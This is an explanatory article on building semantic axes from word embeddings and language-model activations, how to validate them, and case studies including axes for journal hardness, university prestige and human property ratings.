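# Semantic axes from word embeddings as a way to find concepts in language-model activations

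## What is a semantic axis, and what would it mean for one to locate a concept?

A semantic axis is a direction in a space of word meanings that runs from one concept to its opposite, such as from soft to hard or from poor to rich. Researchers compute it from vectors, the lists of numbers a machine-learning system uses to represent words, and then score other words by how far along the axis they lie. Computational linguists and sociologists developed the method and used it to measure, for example, how masculine or upper-class a sport sounds in newspaper prose. Researchers have since applied it to things other than words, such as academic journals. Those in interpretability, the field that studies the internals of large language models, now use nearly the same arithmetic to look for concepts such as harmfulness in the numbers a model computes while processing text.

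The arithmetic gives a direction between any two groups of vectors, even groups picked at random, so getting an axis labelled "soft to hard" is not evidence that the axis measures softness. Most of the difficulty is in finding out whether the label is right.

In the 1950s, well before word embeddings, the psychologist Charles Osgood had people rate words on scales between opposites and found that three dimensions accounted for much of the variation. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, credit Osgood with the first version of the now standard idea that a word's meaning can be represented as a point in space. In their example, "heartbreak" is at (2.5, 5.7, 3.6) and "courageous" is at (8.0, 5.5, 7.4), where the coordinates are pleasantness, emotional intensity and degree of control.

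### From word embeddings to activations

A word embedding uses text in place of Osgood's raters. It assigns each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that appear near it. The simplest version counts those neighbours. In Jurafsky and Martin's Wikipedia counts, "pie" appears near "cherry" 442 times and near "information" 5 times, while "computer" appears near "cherry" twice and near "information" 3,325 times. Such counts are enough to place "cherry" close to "strawberry" and far from "information". Programs such as word2vec and GloVe compress the same kind of evidence into a few hundred numbers per word. Any meaning then has to come from directions and distances, because the individual numbers mean nothing in particular.

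An item's score on an axis, called its projection, can be either a dot product or a cosine similarity. The choice matters because the two treat vector length differently. The dot product multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results, so (a, b) · (c, d) = ac + bd. It is larger when the vectors point in more similar directions, and its magnitude also grows when either vector gets longer. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths, so it depends only on the angle: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, and −1 for opposite directions.

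A language model first looks up each token (a word or piece of a word) in its embedding matrix, a table with one starting vector per token. At this stage "bank" has the same vector in every sentence, just as in a word embedding. The vectors then pass through a series of layers (12 to 96 or more, according to Jurafsky and Martin), and each layer adds information from other tokens in the text. After a few layers, the vector for "bank" in a sentence about a pond differs from the one in a sentence about a loan. The vector at a given layer and position is an activation.

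Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) point out in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* that the embedding matrix consists of weights, which don't change with the text the model reads, so a relation found there applies to every text. A relation found in activations may hold only for the kind of text that produced them.

### Three recipes

Every recipe starts with two poles, the opposed ends of the axis, and with pole words chosen to represent them. An, Kwak and Ahn (2018), in *SemAxis*, average the vectors at each pole and subtract:

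axis = average(hard words) − average(soft words)

A word's score is its cosine similarity with the axis. The two poles can contain different numbers of words, and the words don't have to be paired across poles. An and colleagues built 732 axes this way from pairs of antonyms, and added the nearest neighbours of each starting word to its pole so that no axis would depend on only two words.

The sociological version, in *The Geometry of Culture* (2018), begins from pairs:

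axis = average of (man − woman), (he − she), (him − her), …

The reasoning comes from the word analogy in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". If this analogy holds, "man − woman" is one step along a gender dimension, and so is "he − she". Each pair gives a noisy estimate of the same step, so averaging the differences should cancel some of the noise.

Kozlowski and colleagues also scale each pair's difference to length one before averaging, so that a pair whose words lie far apart doesn't get more weight than the others. They use ten antonym pairs per axis.

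The recipes of An and colleagues and of *The Geometry of Culture* give the same axis if every pole word belongs to exactly one pair. The mean of the differences then equals the difference of the means, because the sums contain the same terms in another order, so it doesn't matter which hard word is paired with which soft one. The results differ when a word appears in several pairs, when the poles differ in size, or when a researcher normalises. *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman, 2022) uses the difference of pole averages, partly because researchers then don't have to collect several matched pairs for every axis.

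Interpretability researchers call their counterpart the difference in means. To find a direction for harmful requests, say, they run harmful and harmless prompts through a model, record the activation at a fixed layer for the last token of each prompt, average each group and subtract. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, write it as

v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the two group averages and the division sets the length to one. This is the SemAxis recipe with whole texts in place of pole words. The result is a candidate concept direction: a direction in activation space that tracks a concept, changes the model's behaviour regarding it, or both.

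### A worked example, and the trouble with zero

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show the main problem. Suppose two hard words are at (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two soft words are at (1, 2) and (1, 4). The hard words average to (4, 2) and the soft words to (1, 3), so the axis from soft to hard is (3, −1).

Pairing the words in the order given produces differences of (2, −1) and (4, −1), and their mean is again (3, −1). Normalising the two differences before averaging gives about (0.93, −0.34), which points about two degrees away from (3, −1). Swapping the partners leaves the unnormalised axis unchanged but turns the normalised one by almost another degree. The angles are small in this four-word example, but they show that the axis depends on how the words are paired when the differences are normalised.

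We can score the poles in the same way. The average of the hard words scores 3 × 4 − 1 × 2 = 10, and the average of the soft words scores 3 × 1 − 1 × 3 = 0. The point halfway between them scores 5, so zero on this scale marks the soft pole rather than "neither hard nor soft."

Centring the data, which means first subtracting a reference point from every vector, fixes this problem. The table uses the midpoint of the poles, (2.5, 2.5), and adds two invented examples, "granite" at (6, 6) and "toast" at (2, 0).

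| Item | Dot product | Cosine | Dot product, centred | Cosine, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard pole average | 10 | 0.71 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Midpoint of the poles | 5 | 0.45 | 0 | undefined |
| Soft pole average | 0 | 0.00 | −5 | −1.00 |
| granite | 12 | 0.45 | 7 | 0.45 |
| toast | 6 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.12 |

Centring subtracts 5 from every dot product, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it does change the ranking by cosine. Before centring, toast has a cosine of 0.95, which is higher than granite's 0.45 and even higher than the hard words' own average. After centring, granite ranks above toast. Toast scored high because it was close to the origin, whose position was arbitrary.

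The same thing can happen in real spaces, where vectors often share a large common component. *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* (2026), a study of models that embed images and text together, justifies using differences on the ground that subtracting the antonym cancels this component. The subtraction removes it from the axis but not from the item being projected, where it adds the same constant to every dot product and distorts every cosine.

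The axis can also be centred in more than one sensible way. Zero means halfway between the poles if the centre is their midpoint, or typical if the centre is the average of all items. With either centre, a word that people find neither hard nor soft may not score zero.

### Carrying an axis and repeating a recipe

Someone who has a good soft-to-hard axis in one embedding may want a similar axis in a language model. They may hope that the vector itself will work in the new space, or that the procedure will work when repeated there with new vectors for the pole words.

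A small change to the example shows that an axis vector carried into another space can fail even where repeating the recipe works. Suppose a second space holds the same words in the same arrangement but lists the two coordinates in the opposite order. The hard average is now at (2, 4) and the soft average at (3, 1). The old axis (3, −1) gives them scores of 2 and 8, wrongly ranking the soft words as harder. Subtracting the soft average from the hard average in the new space gives the axis (−1, 3), and the scores return to 10 and 0.

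Ordinary training does not align the coordinates of two systems. The systems often have different numbers of dimensions, and then the dot product between an axis from one and a vector from the other is undefined. Lucy and colleagues note that word embeddings trained separately on different periods or communities need an extra alignment step before anyone can compare them.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) make this point algebraically for language models in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. At its last step, a model has a vector λ for the text so far and a vector γ for each candidate next word, and the probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ · γ). If we multiply every γ by an invertible matrix and every λ by the inverse transpose of that matrix, all the dot products stay the same. Adding the same vector to every γ also leaves the probabilities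 unchanged, because it shifts every candidate's dot product by the same amount. Training acts only on the probabilities, so it cannot favour one of these versions over another. Two models could therefore behave identically but differ in the angle between almost any two concepts.

An axis built in one space can be used in another if someone first learns a map between the two. Without a map, the failure of a transferred vector is very little evidence about the method that produced it, and the method's success in the second space does not justify reusing the old vector. Interpretability work has mostly repeated the method in the new space instead of transferring vectors. Kozlowski and colleagues rebuilt axes from antonyms in the embedding matrices of language models, and difference in means does the corresponding thing with activations.

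### Three senses of "linear representation"

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a model encodes concepts as directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all of them are. A semantic axis requires only the weak form, and only for its own concept. But "encodes as a direction" is a loose phrase, and Park and colleagues found that people used it to mean three different things.

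In the subspace sense, the differences between the two words in each matched pair all point in the same direction. For example, "woman" minus "man" is parallel to "queen" minus "king". The pair-based recipes rely on this assumption.

In the measurement sense, a concept is linearly represented if a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, can predict the concept's value, such as whether the output will be in French. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "furriness" direction, where a large projection at some layer means that the model represents the input as strongly furry.

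In the intervention sense, a vector locates a concept if adding it to the model's internal state changes that concept and no others. Interpretability researchers call this intervention steering. For example, adding an English-to-French vector should turn the output French without changing, say, the sex of the person being discussed.

Park and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, one vector can satisfy all three senses. The subspace sense leads to measurement through the formula for next-word probabilities, which makes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" equal to λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)). If all female–male differences are positive multiples of one direction, the log-odds for every such pair are a positive multiple of λ's dot product with that direction. Connecting the subspace sense to intervention requires a different way of computing dot products, the causal inner product,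 under which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles.

They tried this on LLaMA-2, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. For each of 27 concepts, they averaged the differences between matched word pairs, as in *The Geometry of Culture*, and compared each pair's difference with a direction computed from the other pairs. Matched pairs aligned with this direction far better than random pairs did for every concept except the relation of a thing to its parts. A direction for French versus Spanish, built from single words, distinguished French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones. When they added the male-to-female vector to the model's activation after the words "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word.

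The theorems cover only the model's last layer, as Park and colleagues acknowledged, but later researchers have relied on them for much more. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that experiments keep finding the cleanest separation and the most effective steering in middle layers, where the theory does not apply, and that nobody has yet explained why. They also argue, with some justification, that the weak hypothesis is nearly unfalsifiable, since any counterexample can turn out not to be one of the "some" features. They recommend limiting each claim to one model, one location in it, one feature and one dataset. The feature itself must be defined precisely, because one study of "gender" turned "king" into "queen" while another looked at sentences about asking a nurse a question, and a result from the first may not hold for the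 second.

### Four standards for judging an axis

An axis is reliable if it gives the same scores when arbitrary choices change, such as the synonyms used for a pole or the random seed used in training. As an internal check, Lucy and colleagues remove one adjective from a pole, rebuild the axis from the others, and see whether the missing word falls on that pole's side. Of 723 axes in GloVe embeddings, 503 passed at both poles on average. The worst failures included east–west and left-handed–right-handed, opposites that people learn by pointing and that appear in similar sentences.

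An axis can pass that check and still measure the wrong thing, so it must also agree with outside evidence. *The Geometry of Culture* used a survey in which 398 people rated 59 items, such as steak, on scales from 0 to 100, such as very feminine to very masculine. Such evidence must not be used to build the axis. Weighting the word pairs to fit the survey would have raised the agreement automatically, and the survey would no longer have been an independent test. For a concept inside a language model, there may be no survey, so researchers usually use labelled texts instead.

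An axis is specific if it tracks the concept it is named after rather than a related one. People tend to call soft things kind as well, so a soft-to-hard axis could agree fairly well with ratings of softness while measuring niceness. Lucy and colleagues found that health occupations were strongly associated with the pole "unhealthy", presumably because doctors work among the sick. This association is not evidence that doctors are ill. Park and colleagues describe the same problem with probes: if French text were mostly about men, a probe for French could also detect maleness without anyone noticing.

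One way to test whether an axis measures its concept or a correlated one is to break the correlation on purpose. Karlekar and colleagues extract directions from data in which prompt style correlates with harmfulness, then test them on data where that correlation is weaker, absent or reversed. Researchers disagree about how much overlap between axes to tolerate. Kozlowski and colleagues argue that some overlap is part of the words' meaning, and that removing it may distort the concepts. Validity, meaning whether an axis measures the concept it is named after, consists of outside agreement and specificity.

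Effect on behaviour is the only one of the four standards that does not apply to plain word embeddings, because they produce no behaviour. In a language model, a direction in the activations may predict a concept very well even if the rest of the computation does not use that information. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use, and a probe gives evidence only of formation. Showing use requires changing the activation and observing the output.

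That test needs its own precautions, because a large enough shift in any direction will disturb a model. When Kozlowski and colleagues shifted words along their axes, they limited the added vector to 0.35 times the length of the word's own vector, which preliminary tests had shown would leave the output coherent. They then measured the change on the intended scale and on the other 27. Shifting "winter" towards beautiful also made the model more likely to call it kind.

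## How did a study of journals derive an axis from soft to hard science?

Word2vec learns word embeddings from neighbouring words, but it can also be trained on other sequences in which related things tend to occur close together. In *Neural Embeddings of Scholarly Periodicals Reveal Complex Disciplinary Organizations*, Peng, Ke and colleagues (2020) made such sequences out of citations and used them to train vectors for academic journals. They then drew an axis from the "soft" sciences to the "hard" ones.

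### Citation trails as sentences

Peng and colleagues began with 53 million papers and the citations between them. They generated random walks, each starting at one paper and repeatedly moving to a paper picked at random from the current paper's references. They then replaced each paper with the journal or conference series that published it, so a walk became a list of periodicals, such as the invented example *American Sociological Review*, *Demography*, *The Lancet*. They treated each list as a sentence and each periodical as a word, and used word2vec to give each of 20,835 periodicals a vector of 100 numbers.

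The training uses no information about a journal's methods or wording. Two journals get similar vectors if they appear near the same other journals in the trails, which can happen for odd reasons. *Mapping the changing structure of science through diachronic periodical embeddings* (Lyu and Ke, 2025) trained separate vectors for each decade in the same way and found that *Proceedings of the Royal Society B*, a biology journal, moved close to computer vision journals in the 1980s because it had published a few computer vision papers that the field cited heavily.

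A mathematical result about word2vec gives a more exact idea of what position means here. Murray, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised embedding of trajectories captures the latent structure of scientific migration*, applied the program to scientists' moves between institutions. They proved that, under idealised conditions, it models the number of times items i and j occur side by side as

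T(i, j) = C · P(i) · P(j) · exp(vᵢ · vⱼ)

where P is how frequent an item is, v is its vector and C is a constant. The dot product of two vectors is therefore the logarithm of how much more often the two items meet than their frequencies alone would predict (up to the constant). Real training only approximates this.

A journal's score on the axis is its average dot product with the mathematics and physics journals minus its average dot product with the social science journals, so the constant in the formula cancels. If the journal occurs next to mathematics journals eight times as often as chance predicts, and next to social science journals twice as often, its score is ln 8 − ln 2, or about 1.4. Cosine similarity rescales that number but keeps its sign. The score therefore measures how much closer a journal is to one group than to the other in the citation network, and "hardness" is an interpretation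 of it.

### The soft-to-hard axis and the social-to-life axis

Peng and colleagues applied the SemAxis method to journals instead of words. Journals in Social Sciences and Humanities formed the soft pole, and those in Math and Physics formed the hard pole. Ahn, who co-created SemAxis, also worked on the study.

The social sciences and humanities fall at the soft end of the resulting order, and mathematics and physics at the hard end. The life and health sciences lie in between, with computer science well towards the hard end. A second axis runs from the social sciences to the life sciences, and computer science falls at the social end. It falls there because a projection only compares a journal with the two poles, and computer science is closer to the social sciences than to the life sciences.

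Lyu and Ke later replaced the single line with a triangle whose corners are the average vectors of physical, life and health science journals. They scored each journal by its cosine similarity to each corner and rescaled the three scores to sum to one. Social science journals, which had no corner of their own, tended to fall closer to the physical and health corners than to the life corner. Here too, a score shows which of the available poles a journal is nearest to, but little about what kind of journal it is.

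The ends of any such order are fixed before anyone looks at the data. If M is the average of the hard journals and S the average of the soft ones, the gap between their scores on the axis is

(M − S) · M − (M − S) · S = ‖M − S‖²

which is positive for any two groups whose averages differ at all. Mathematics would have come out "harder" than sociology even if the embedding had been poor. Only the order of the fields in between, and of the journals within each field, could have turned out otherwise.

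### Why seven journals are enough

Peng and colleagues checked the axis by rebuilding it from small random samples of the pole journals. Even when they used under 1% of these journals, the new ranking had a rank correlation above 0.9 with the original. There are 738 Math and Physics journals, so about seven are enough to represent the whole field.

This sounds more impressive than it is, because averaging removes most of the noise. Suppose a typical journal lies as far from its own field's average as the two fields' averages lie from each other. The average of n randomly chosen journals then misses the field's true average by about 1/√n of that distance. In a space of 100 dimensions, nearly all of the miss is at right angles to the axis. With n journals at each pole, the cosine similarity between the rebuilt axis and the full one is about

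1 / √(1 + 2/n)

which is 0.58 for one journal per pole, 0.88 for seven and 0.98 for fifty. The assumption about distances is only for illustration, but any two well-separated fields will behave like this.

The resampling check rules out the possibility that the poles were random mixtures of journals. If they had been, their true averages would nearly coincide, and every small sample would give a different axis. The check therefore shows that physicists and social scientists cite different journals, which was already known. An axis from dentistry to astronomy would presumably pass too. This is evidence that the axis is reliable, but not that it is valid.

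Resampling the poles also leaves the embedding unchanged. Treny Ortega (2026), in *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?*, varied the embedding by running the titles and abstracts of 500,000 papers through ten different text models. The average positions of 26 research areas relative to each other were largely the same across models, with a mean similarity of 0.94 on a measure where values near 1 mean nearly the same arrangement. Randomly formed groups of papers scored about 0.63. The positions of individual papers varied much more between models. Within one area and five-year period, two models shared on average only eight of the 25 papers closest to a given paper.

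More worryingly, a comparison between areas can be repeatable within one embedding and reversed in another. Treny Ortega compared pairs of areas to see which had its papers spread over wider angles, and repeated each comparison with different selections of papers. For 81% of the 325 pairs, at least two models gave opposite results, each of which held in every selection. Many of these reversals involved small differences, and the share falls to 30% if the gap has to exceed 5%.

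Treny Ortega studied text models and measured spread, so the results don't directly test an axis built from citations. But they suggest that switching to a different embedding would change the order of individual journals on the soft-to-hard axis more than the order of whole fields.

### Sociology to finance

Peng and colleagues also tested the axis by rebuilding it from social science journals alone, with Sociology as the soft pole and Finance as the hard one, and scoring every periodical again. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the original, even though neither pole contained any physics. The average across nine such pairs of subfields was also 0.73. For the axis from social to life sciences, the correlation was 0.82 for one pair and 0.71 on average.

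The correlation of 0.73 between the two rankings is the best evidence in the study, because the direction from sociology to finance did not have to resemble the direction from social science to physics. A correlation of that size means that one ranking accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.73² ≈ 0.53).

But an axis that measured only citation closeness to mathematics, rather than hardness, would pass this test too. Finance and the other subfields that served as hard poles use a lot of mathematics. Their papers cite statistics and applied mathematics, so random walks through finance journals reach mathematics journals more often than walks through sociology journals do.

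Peng and colleagues ran the within-field test only at the social science end. A matching test at the other end would take two subfields of mathematics and physics, one thought softer than the other, and check whether the axis between them also ranks sociology as softer than chemistry. The test would be more informative if the harder subfield used less mathematics, for example a strict experimental specialty with few equations paired with a speculative one with many.

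### Measures of hardness that already existed

The axis could have been checked against outside measures, because sociologists and psychologists had been measuring hardness for decades. *Science and its significant other* (2017), a history of how bibliometric research has treated the humanities, describes a 1967 study by the sociologist Norman Storer. He took two journals from each of ten fields and one issue from each of five years between 1926 and 1966. Among other things, he counted tables and references that gave authors' initials instead of first names. Storer grouped sociology, political science and psychology as soft, botany, zoology and economics as medium hard, and physics, chemistry and biochemistry as hard.

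Biochemistry would be a good test of the journal axis. Storer grouped it with physics, but its citations link it closely to biology and medicine. If biochemistry journals fall among the medical ones, the axis probably reflects which journals cite each other.

Another source is Anthony Biglan's 1973 survey of how academics at a large university and a small college perceived the similarities between disciplines. According to Stoecker (1993), the answers yielded three dimensions: hard–soft, pure–applied and life–nonlife. Two of these look a lot like the axes that Peng and colleagues built. Peng and colleagues could easily have ranked the journal averages for Biglan's disciplines and compared them with his hard–soft scores.

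Smith, Best and colleagues (2000), in *Scientific Graphs and the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, measured how much journals use graphs. According to the encyclopedia article *Hard and soft science*, graph use correlated with hardness at 0.97 across seven disciplines and at 0.93 across ten subfields of psychology. The psychology figure matters more here because it provides an external measure within a single field, which was missing from the test with sociology and finance. Fanelli and Glänzel (2013), in *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences*, sampled nearly 29,000 papers from 12 disciplines to test whether the sciences form a graded hierarchy, a two-way split or neither.

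All of these measures are disputable. Fanelli concedes in *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* that softness "has no precise definition", although many research practices change almost linearly from mathematics to the humanities. His earlier article *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences* cites evidence that physicists agree with each other about as much as sociologists do when they judge colleagues and research proposals. If the journal axis disagreed with one of these measures, it wouldn't be obvious which was wrong. Agreement with several of them would still have been much better evidence than agreement between two axes from the same embedding.

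One can also look for a soft-to-hard dimension without choosing poles. In *Multidimensional Mapping of Book Circulation in a University Library*, McGrath used the books that students in each subject borrowed to compute how similar forty academic departments were, then mapped the departments in two or three dimensions. McGrath judged that one dimension could "confidently" be called hard–soft and, with much less confidence, that a second could be called pure–applied. McGrath still chose these names after seeing the map, but the borrowing data could have failed to produce a hard–soft dimension, whereas subtracting one pole from another always produces an axis.

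### Axes that researchers compared with outside data

Two years before the journal study, its co-author Qing Ke built a similar axis for medicine and checked it more thoroughly. *Identifying translational science through embeddings of controlled vocabularies* (Ke, 2018) places papers on a scale from basic research to clinical practice. Experts at the US National Library of Medicine tag papers with standard keywords, and Ke trained a 10-number vector for each keyword based on how often keywords occur together. The axis runs from a basic pole, the average vector of keywords about cells, molecules and animals, to an applied pole, the average vector of keywords about humans. A paper's score is the average cosine similarity between its keywords' vectors and the axis.

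Clinical trials scored on the applied side, with a median of 0.42. This is unsurprising, since trials involve people and human keywords define the applied pole. The scores by trial phase are better evidence. All four phases study humans, but the median score rose from Phase I, the earliest tests, to Phase IV, the studies of treatments already in use.

Ke also used four journals that Francis Narin and colleagues had assigned to levels of research in 1976. From most basic to most clinical, their median scores were −0.22 (*Journal of Biological Chemistry*), −0.11 (*Journal of Clinical Investigation*), 0.41 (*New England Journal of Medicine*) and 0.52 (*JAMA*). The scores rise in Narin's order, though four journals would fall into that order by chance one time in 24.

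A third comparison used seven categories of paper defined by Griffin Weber, whose measure of research level is higher for more basic work.

| Keywords in the paper | Weber's research level | Ke's median score |
|---|---|---|
| Cell only | 3.78 | −0.15 |
| Cell and animal | 3.68 | −0.19 |
| Cell, animal and human | 3.40 | −0.10 |
| Animal only | 3.15 | −0.06 |
| Cell and human | 2.85 | 0.10 |
| Animal and human | 2.10 | 0.14 |
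| Human only | 1.59 | 0.48 |

Ke describes the two orders as the same, but the top two categories swap places. The categories use the same kinds of keyword as the poles, so human-only papers were always likely to come last. The more interesting result is that papers with all three kinds of keyword come out as more basic than animal-only papers on both measures, which the choice of poles doesn't guarantee.

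Ke acknowledges that the definition is debatable, because some research on humans, such as much of neuroscience, is basic. Papers tagged with both "Humans" and "Magnetic Resonance Imaging" scored as less applied than papers on health practice but were still on the applied side. *Tracking biomedical articles along the translational continuum* (2022) proposes a successor that uses embeddings of biomedical entities and of whole documents, so it can also score papers without the library's keywords.

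Lyu and Ke tested their embeddings by decade on *Nature*, which publishes in many fields. When a field made up a larger share of *Nature*'s papers, the journal's vector tended to be relatively closer to that field, and the share explained about 53% of the variation in relative closeness. However, they assigned each *Nature* paper to the field that most of its references came from, and the embedding also learns from references, so the two measures aren't independent. The test is a useful check that the training preserved the citation patterns, but it can't show that those patterns reflect the content of the papers.

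In a small experiment in *Semantic and Relational Spaces in Science of Science* (2020), the same method worked in one embedding and failed in another. The experiment drew an axis from one journal, *Isis*, which covers the history of science, to another, the *Journal of Informetrics*. In vectors from BERT, a language model applied to the papers' text, seven journals fell close to *Isis*, nearly all of them in the history and philosophy of science. In vectors from a graph neural network, the library and information science journals fell in the middle of the axis, so it no longer separated the fields as intended.

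Prestige is easier to check than hardness because organisations publish rankings of it. *A semantic atlas of journals* reports a "quality axis" that recovers prestige hierarchies among journals, using vectors computed from more than 30 million abstracts. Murray and colleagues tested a prestige axis for universities in more detail. They took more than three million scientists who had more than one affiliation between 2008 and 2019, and treated each scientist's sequence of institutions as a sentence. The high pole was the average vector of the top five US universities in the *Times* ranking, and the low pole was the average vector of five from the bottom. They matched the two groups by region so that the axis wouldn't simply reflect geography.

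Across 145 universities, the order on this axis had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the *Times* ranking. The sociology and finance test also gave 0.73, but this result is a different kind of evidence because the second ranking comes from outside the embedding. The ten pole universities came from the *Times* ranking, so their agreement with it is partly built in, but the ranking did not affect where the other universities fell. The axis order had a correlation of 0.77 with citation scores from the separate Leiden ranking. The two published rankings correlate at 0.87, which is a rough guide to how high the axis could reasonably have scored.

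The correlation with the *Times* ranking fell to 0.46 when the poles were only the top and bottom universities. As with the journals, averaging matters because the vector of any one university also reflects its region, size and specialties. The University of San Francisco ranked higher on the axis than in the *Times*, possibly because it exchanges staff with prestigious neighbours, while large state universities such as Arizona State ranked lower. Of the ten countries with the most universities in the Leiden ranking, all except China had a correlation of at least 0.5.

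Murray and colleagues also compared the axis with measures that need no embedding. The total strength of each university's links in the network of moves had a correlation of 0.73 with the *Times* ranking, and a measure that gives extra weight to links with well-connected universities had a correlation of 0.76. The axis was therefore no better at ranking universities than these simpler measures of the same data. It can also score research institutes and government bodies, which rankings often leave out. Those scores correlate with the organisations' citation impact, but Murray and colleagues call them speculative.

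## How closely do word-embedding axes match human ratings?

Psychologists and linguists have collected ratings of words for decades, so word axes are easier to check against outside evidence than journal axes. Studies usually report either the correlation between axis scores and human ratings or pairwise accuracy, which is the share of item pairs that the axis puts in the same order as the raters do. For a size axis, one such pair might be a hamster and a seal. Random guessing gives a pairwise accuracy of about 50%.

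### Sentiment, gender and class

An and colleagues tested SemAxis on one axis, from bad to good, because reliable ratings for it already existed. They put ten words at each pole, including "lovely" and "horrible", and used word2vec vectors trained on Google News. A randomly chosen positive word outscored a randomly chosen negative one 92.2% of the time. Three other, more elaborate methods did slightly worse, and the best reached 91.0%.

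Graded ratings are a harder test than a positive/negative split. On them, the axis had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.48, so it ordered about 74% of pairs correctly ((1 + 0.48)/2 = 0.74).

An and colleagues did not test the other 731 axes this way. They took the antonyms for these axes from ConceptNet, a database of relations between concepts, and asked crowd workers only whether the two words in each pair were opposites. They argue that the sentiment result should generalise because they built every axis the same way. That seems optimistic, because pleasantness was one of the three dimensions that Osgood found behind many other ratings, and so is probably among the easiest properties to recover.

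*The Geometry of Culture* tested three axes, using its survey of 59 items from seven domains such as food, sports and first names. The correlations with the survey depended on both the axis and the embedding:

| Text behind the embedding | Class | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books, 2000–2012 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Google News | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

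The items and raters were essentially the same in every row, so the wide range for race must come from the embeddings or the poles. One likely cause is that the Google Books text was all in lower case, which merged "Black" with the colour and reduced the word pairs for the race axis from seven to five. Google Books also includes many technical works that contain little about race.

The same study used a 1958 survey in which 30 students rated words on 20 scales, including hard–soft. The study compared the ratings of 349 words with axes in an embedding of books from the 1950s. All 20 correlations were positive and statistically significant, and six exceeded 0.60, including those for kind–cruel and good–bad. Rounded–angular had one of the weaker correlations, and the students had rated most words near the middle of that scale.

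### Size, danger and cost

Class and gender are social conventions, so one might expect text to reflect them. In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) tested whether axes also capture properties of objects, such as the size of animals. They ran 52 experiments, each pairing one of nine categories with one of 17 properties. In each, 25 people used a sliding scale to rate the category's items, usually 50, on that property.

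For each property, the researchers chose three words per pole, such as "large", "big" and "huge" against "small", "little" and "tiny". They subtracted each word vector at one pole from each at the other in GloVe, and averaged the nine differences to get the axis. The raters saw the same words at the ends of their scale, so a mismatch between the ratings and the axis can't be due to defining them with different words.

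The median correlation was 0.47, and the median pairwise accuracy was 65%. Disagreement among raters explains little of the shortfall. When Grand and colleagues split the raters in half, the two halves' averages typically correlated at 0.94. The results varied enormously between properties, and between categories for the same property:

| Property | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Gender | names 0.94, professions 0.92, sports 0.85, mythological creatures 0.82, clothing 0.81, animals 0.70 |
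| Danger | weather 0.79, mythological creatures 0.72, cities 0.71, animals 0.60, professions 0.45, sports 0.38 |
| Size | mythological creatures 0.70, animals 0.67, US states 0.35, cities 0.14 |
| Intelligence | names 0.65, sports 0.61, professions 0.47, cities 0.18, US states 0.11, animals 0.08 |
| Speed | animals 0.36, sports 0.03 |
| Weight | animals 0.07 |
| Cost | US states 0.02, clothing −0.09, cities −0.16 |

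The gender and danger axes worked in every category, while the cost axis worked in none. Most of the failures involve quantities that people seldom mention when they write about something, such as the price of trousers or the speed of golf. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the size axis worked for animals and the weight axis didn't, although large animals are heavy. Perhaps words such as "light" and "heavy" have too many other meanings. Similarly, a wealth axis correlated at 0.37 with ratings of how wealthy clothes seem, while the cost axis failed on the same clothes, so the embedding evidently contains information about expensive clothing that the cost axis misses.

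So a low correlation doesn't show that the information is absent from the embedding. It shows that this particular direction failed to recover it.

Grand and colleagues also tested whether an axis needs both poles. When they projected items onto the average of one pole alone, the median correlation fell to 0.06. This fits the idea that subtraction removes a component both poles share, and is a good reason not to replace an axis with "similarity to the word *big*".

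### Why gender does better than race

In *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?*, Joseph and Morgan (2020) surveyed beliefs about 57 kinds of people, such as judges, daughters and thugs, on 17 dimensions. These included gender, age, five racial or ethnic categories, and associations with institutions such as medicine. They then tried many combinations of embedding, pole words and scoring formula, and added three older surveys to their own.

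Across all of these, the average correlation was 0.32. The dimension being measured mattered more than the method of measuring it, and gender did much better than any of the racial categories. (The pole words had little effect, except that for gender one poor choice lowered the correlation by about 0.5.)

The likeliest reason is statistical. Suppose an axis reproduces the human ratings with some random error added. If s is the spread (standard deviation) of the ratings and e is the spread of the error, the correlation is

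r = s / √(s² + e²)

An axis can correlate less with human ratings just because the ratings vary less. In *The Geometry of Culture*, ratings on the race scale had a spread of 32.5 points out of 100 for first names but only 4.7 for clothing. If the axis had an error of 20 points for both, its correlation with the ratings would be 0.85 for names and 0.23 for clothing. The actual results were also better for names. The Google News axis correctly ordered 94.7% of the name pairs that raters clearly distinguished, but only 55.0% of such clothing pairs.

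Joseph and Morgan found that, across their 17 dimensions, the embeddings matched the average ratings better on dimensions where those ratings varied more, with a correlation of 0.91 between variation and match. They point out that the embeddings might no longer capture gender better than race if someone repeated the study with heavily racialised identities that aren't gendered. The better result for gender therefore depends partly on which identities the survey included.

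When labelling others, people relied most on the dimensions with the most variation. In a second survey, 402 people answered questions such as who is most likely to be seen with a mother. A dimension's variation correlated at 0.86 with its importance in those answers. An axis is therefore most dependable for distinctions that people already make constantly.

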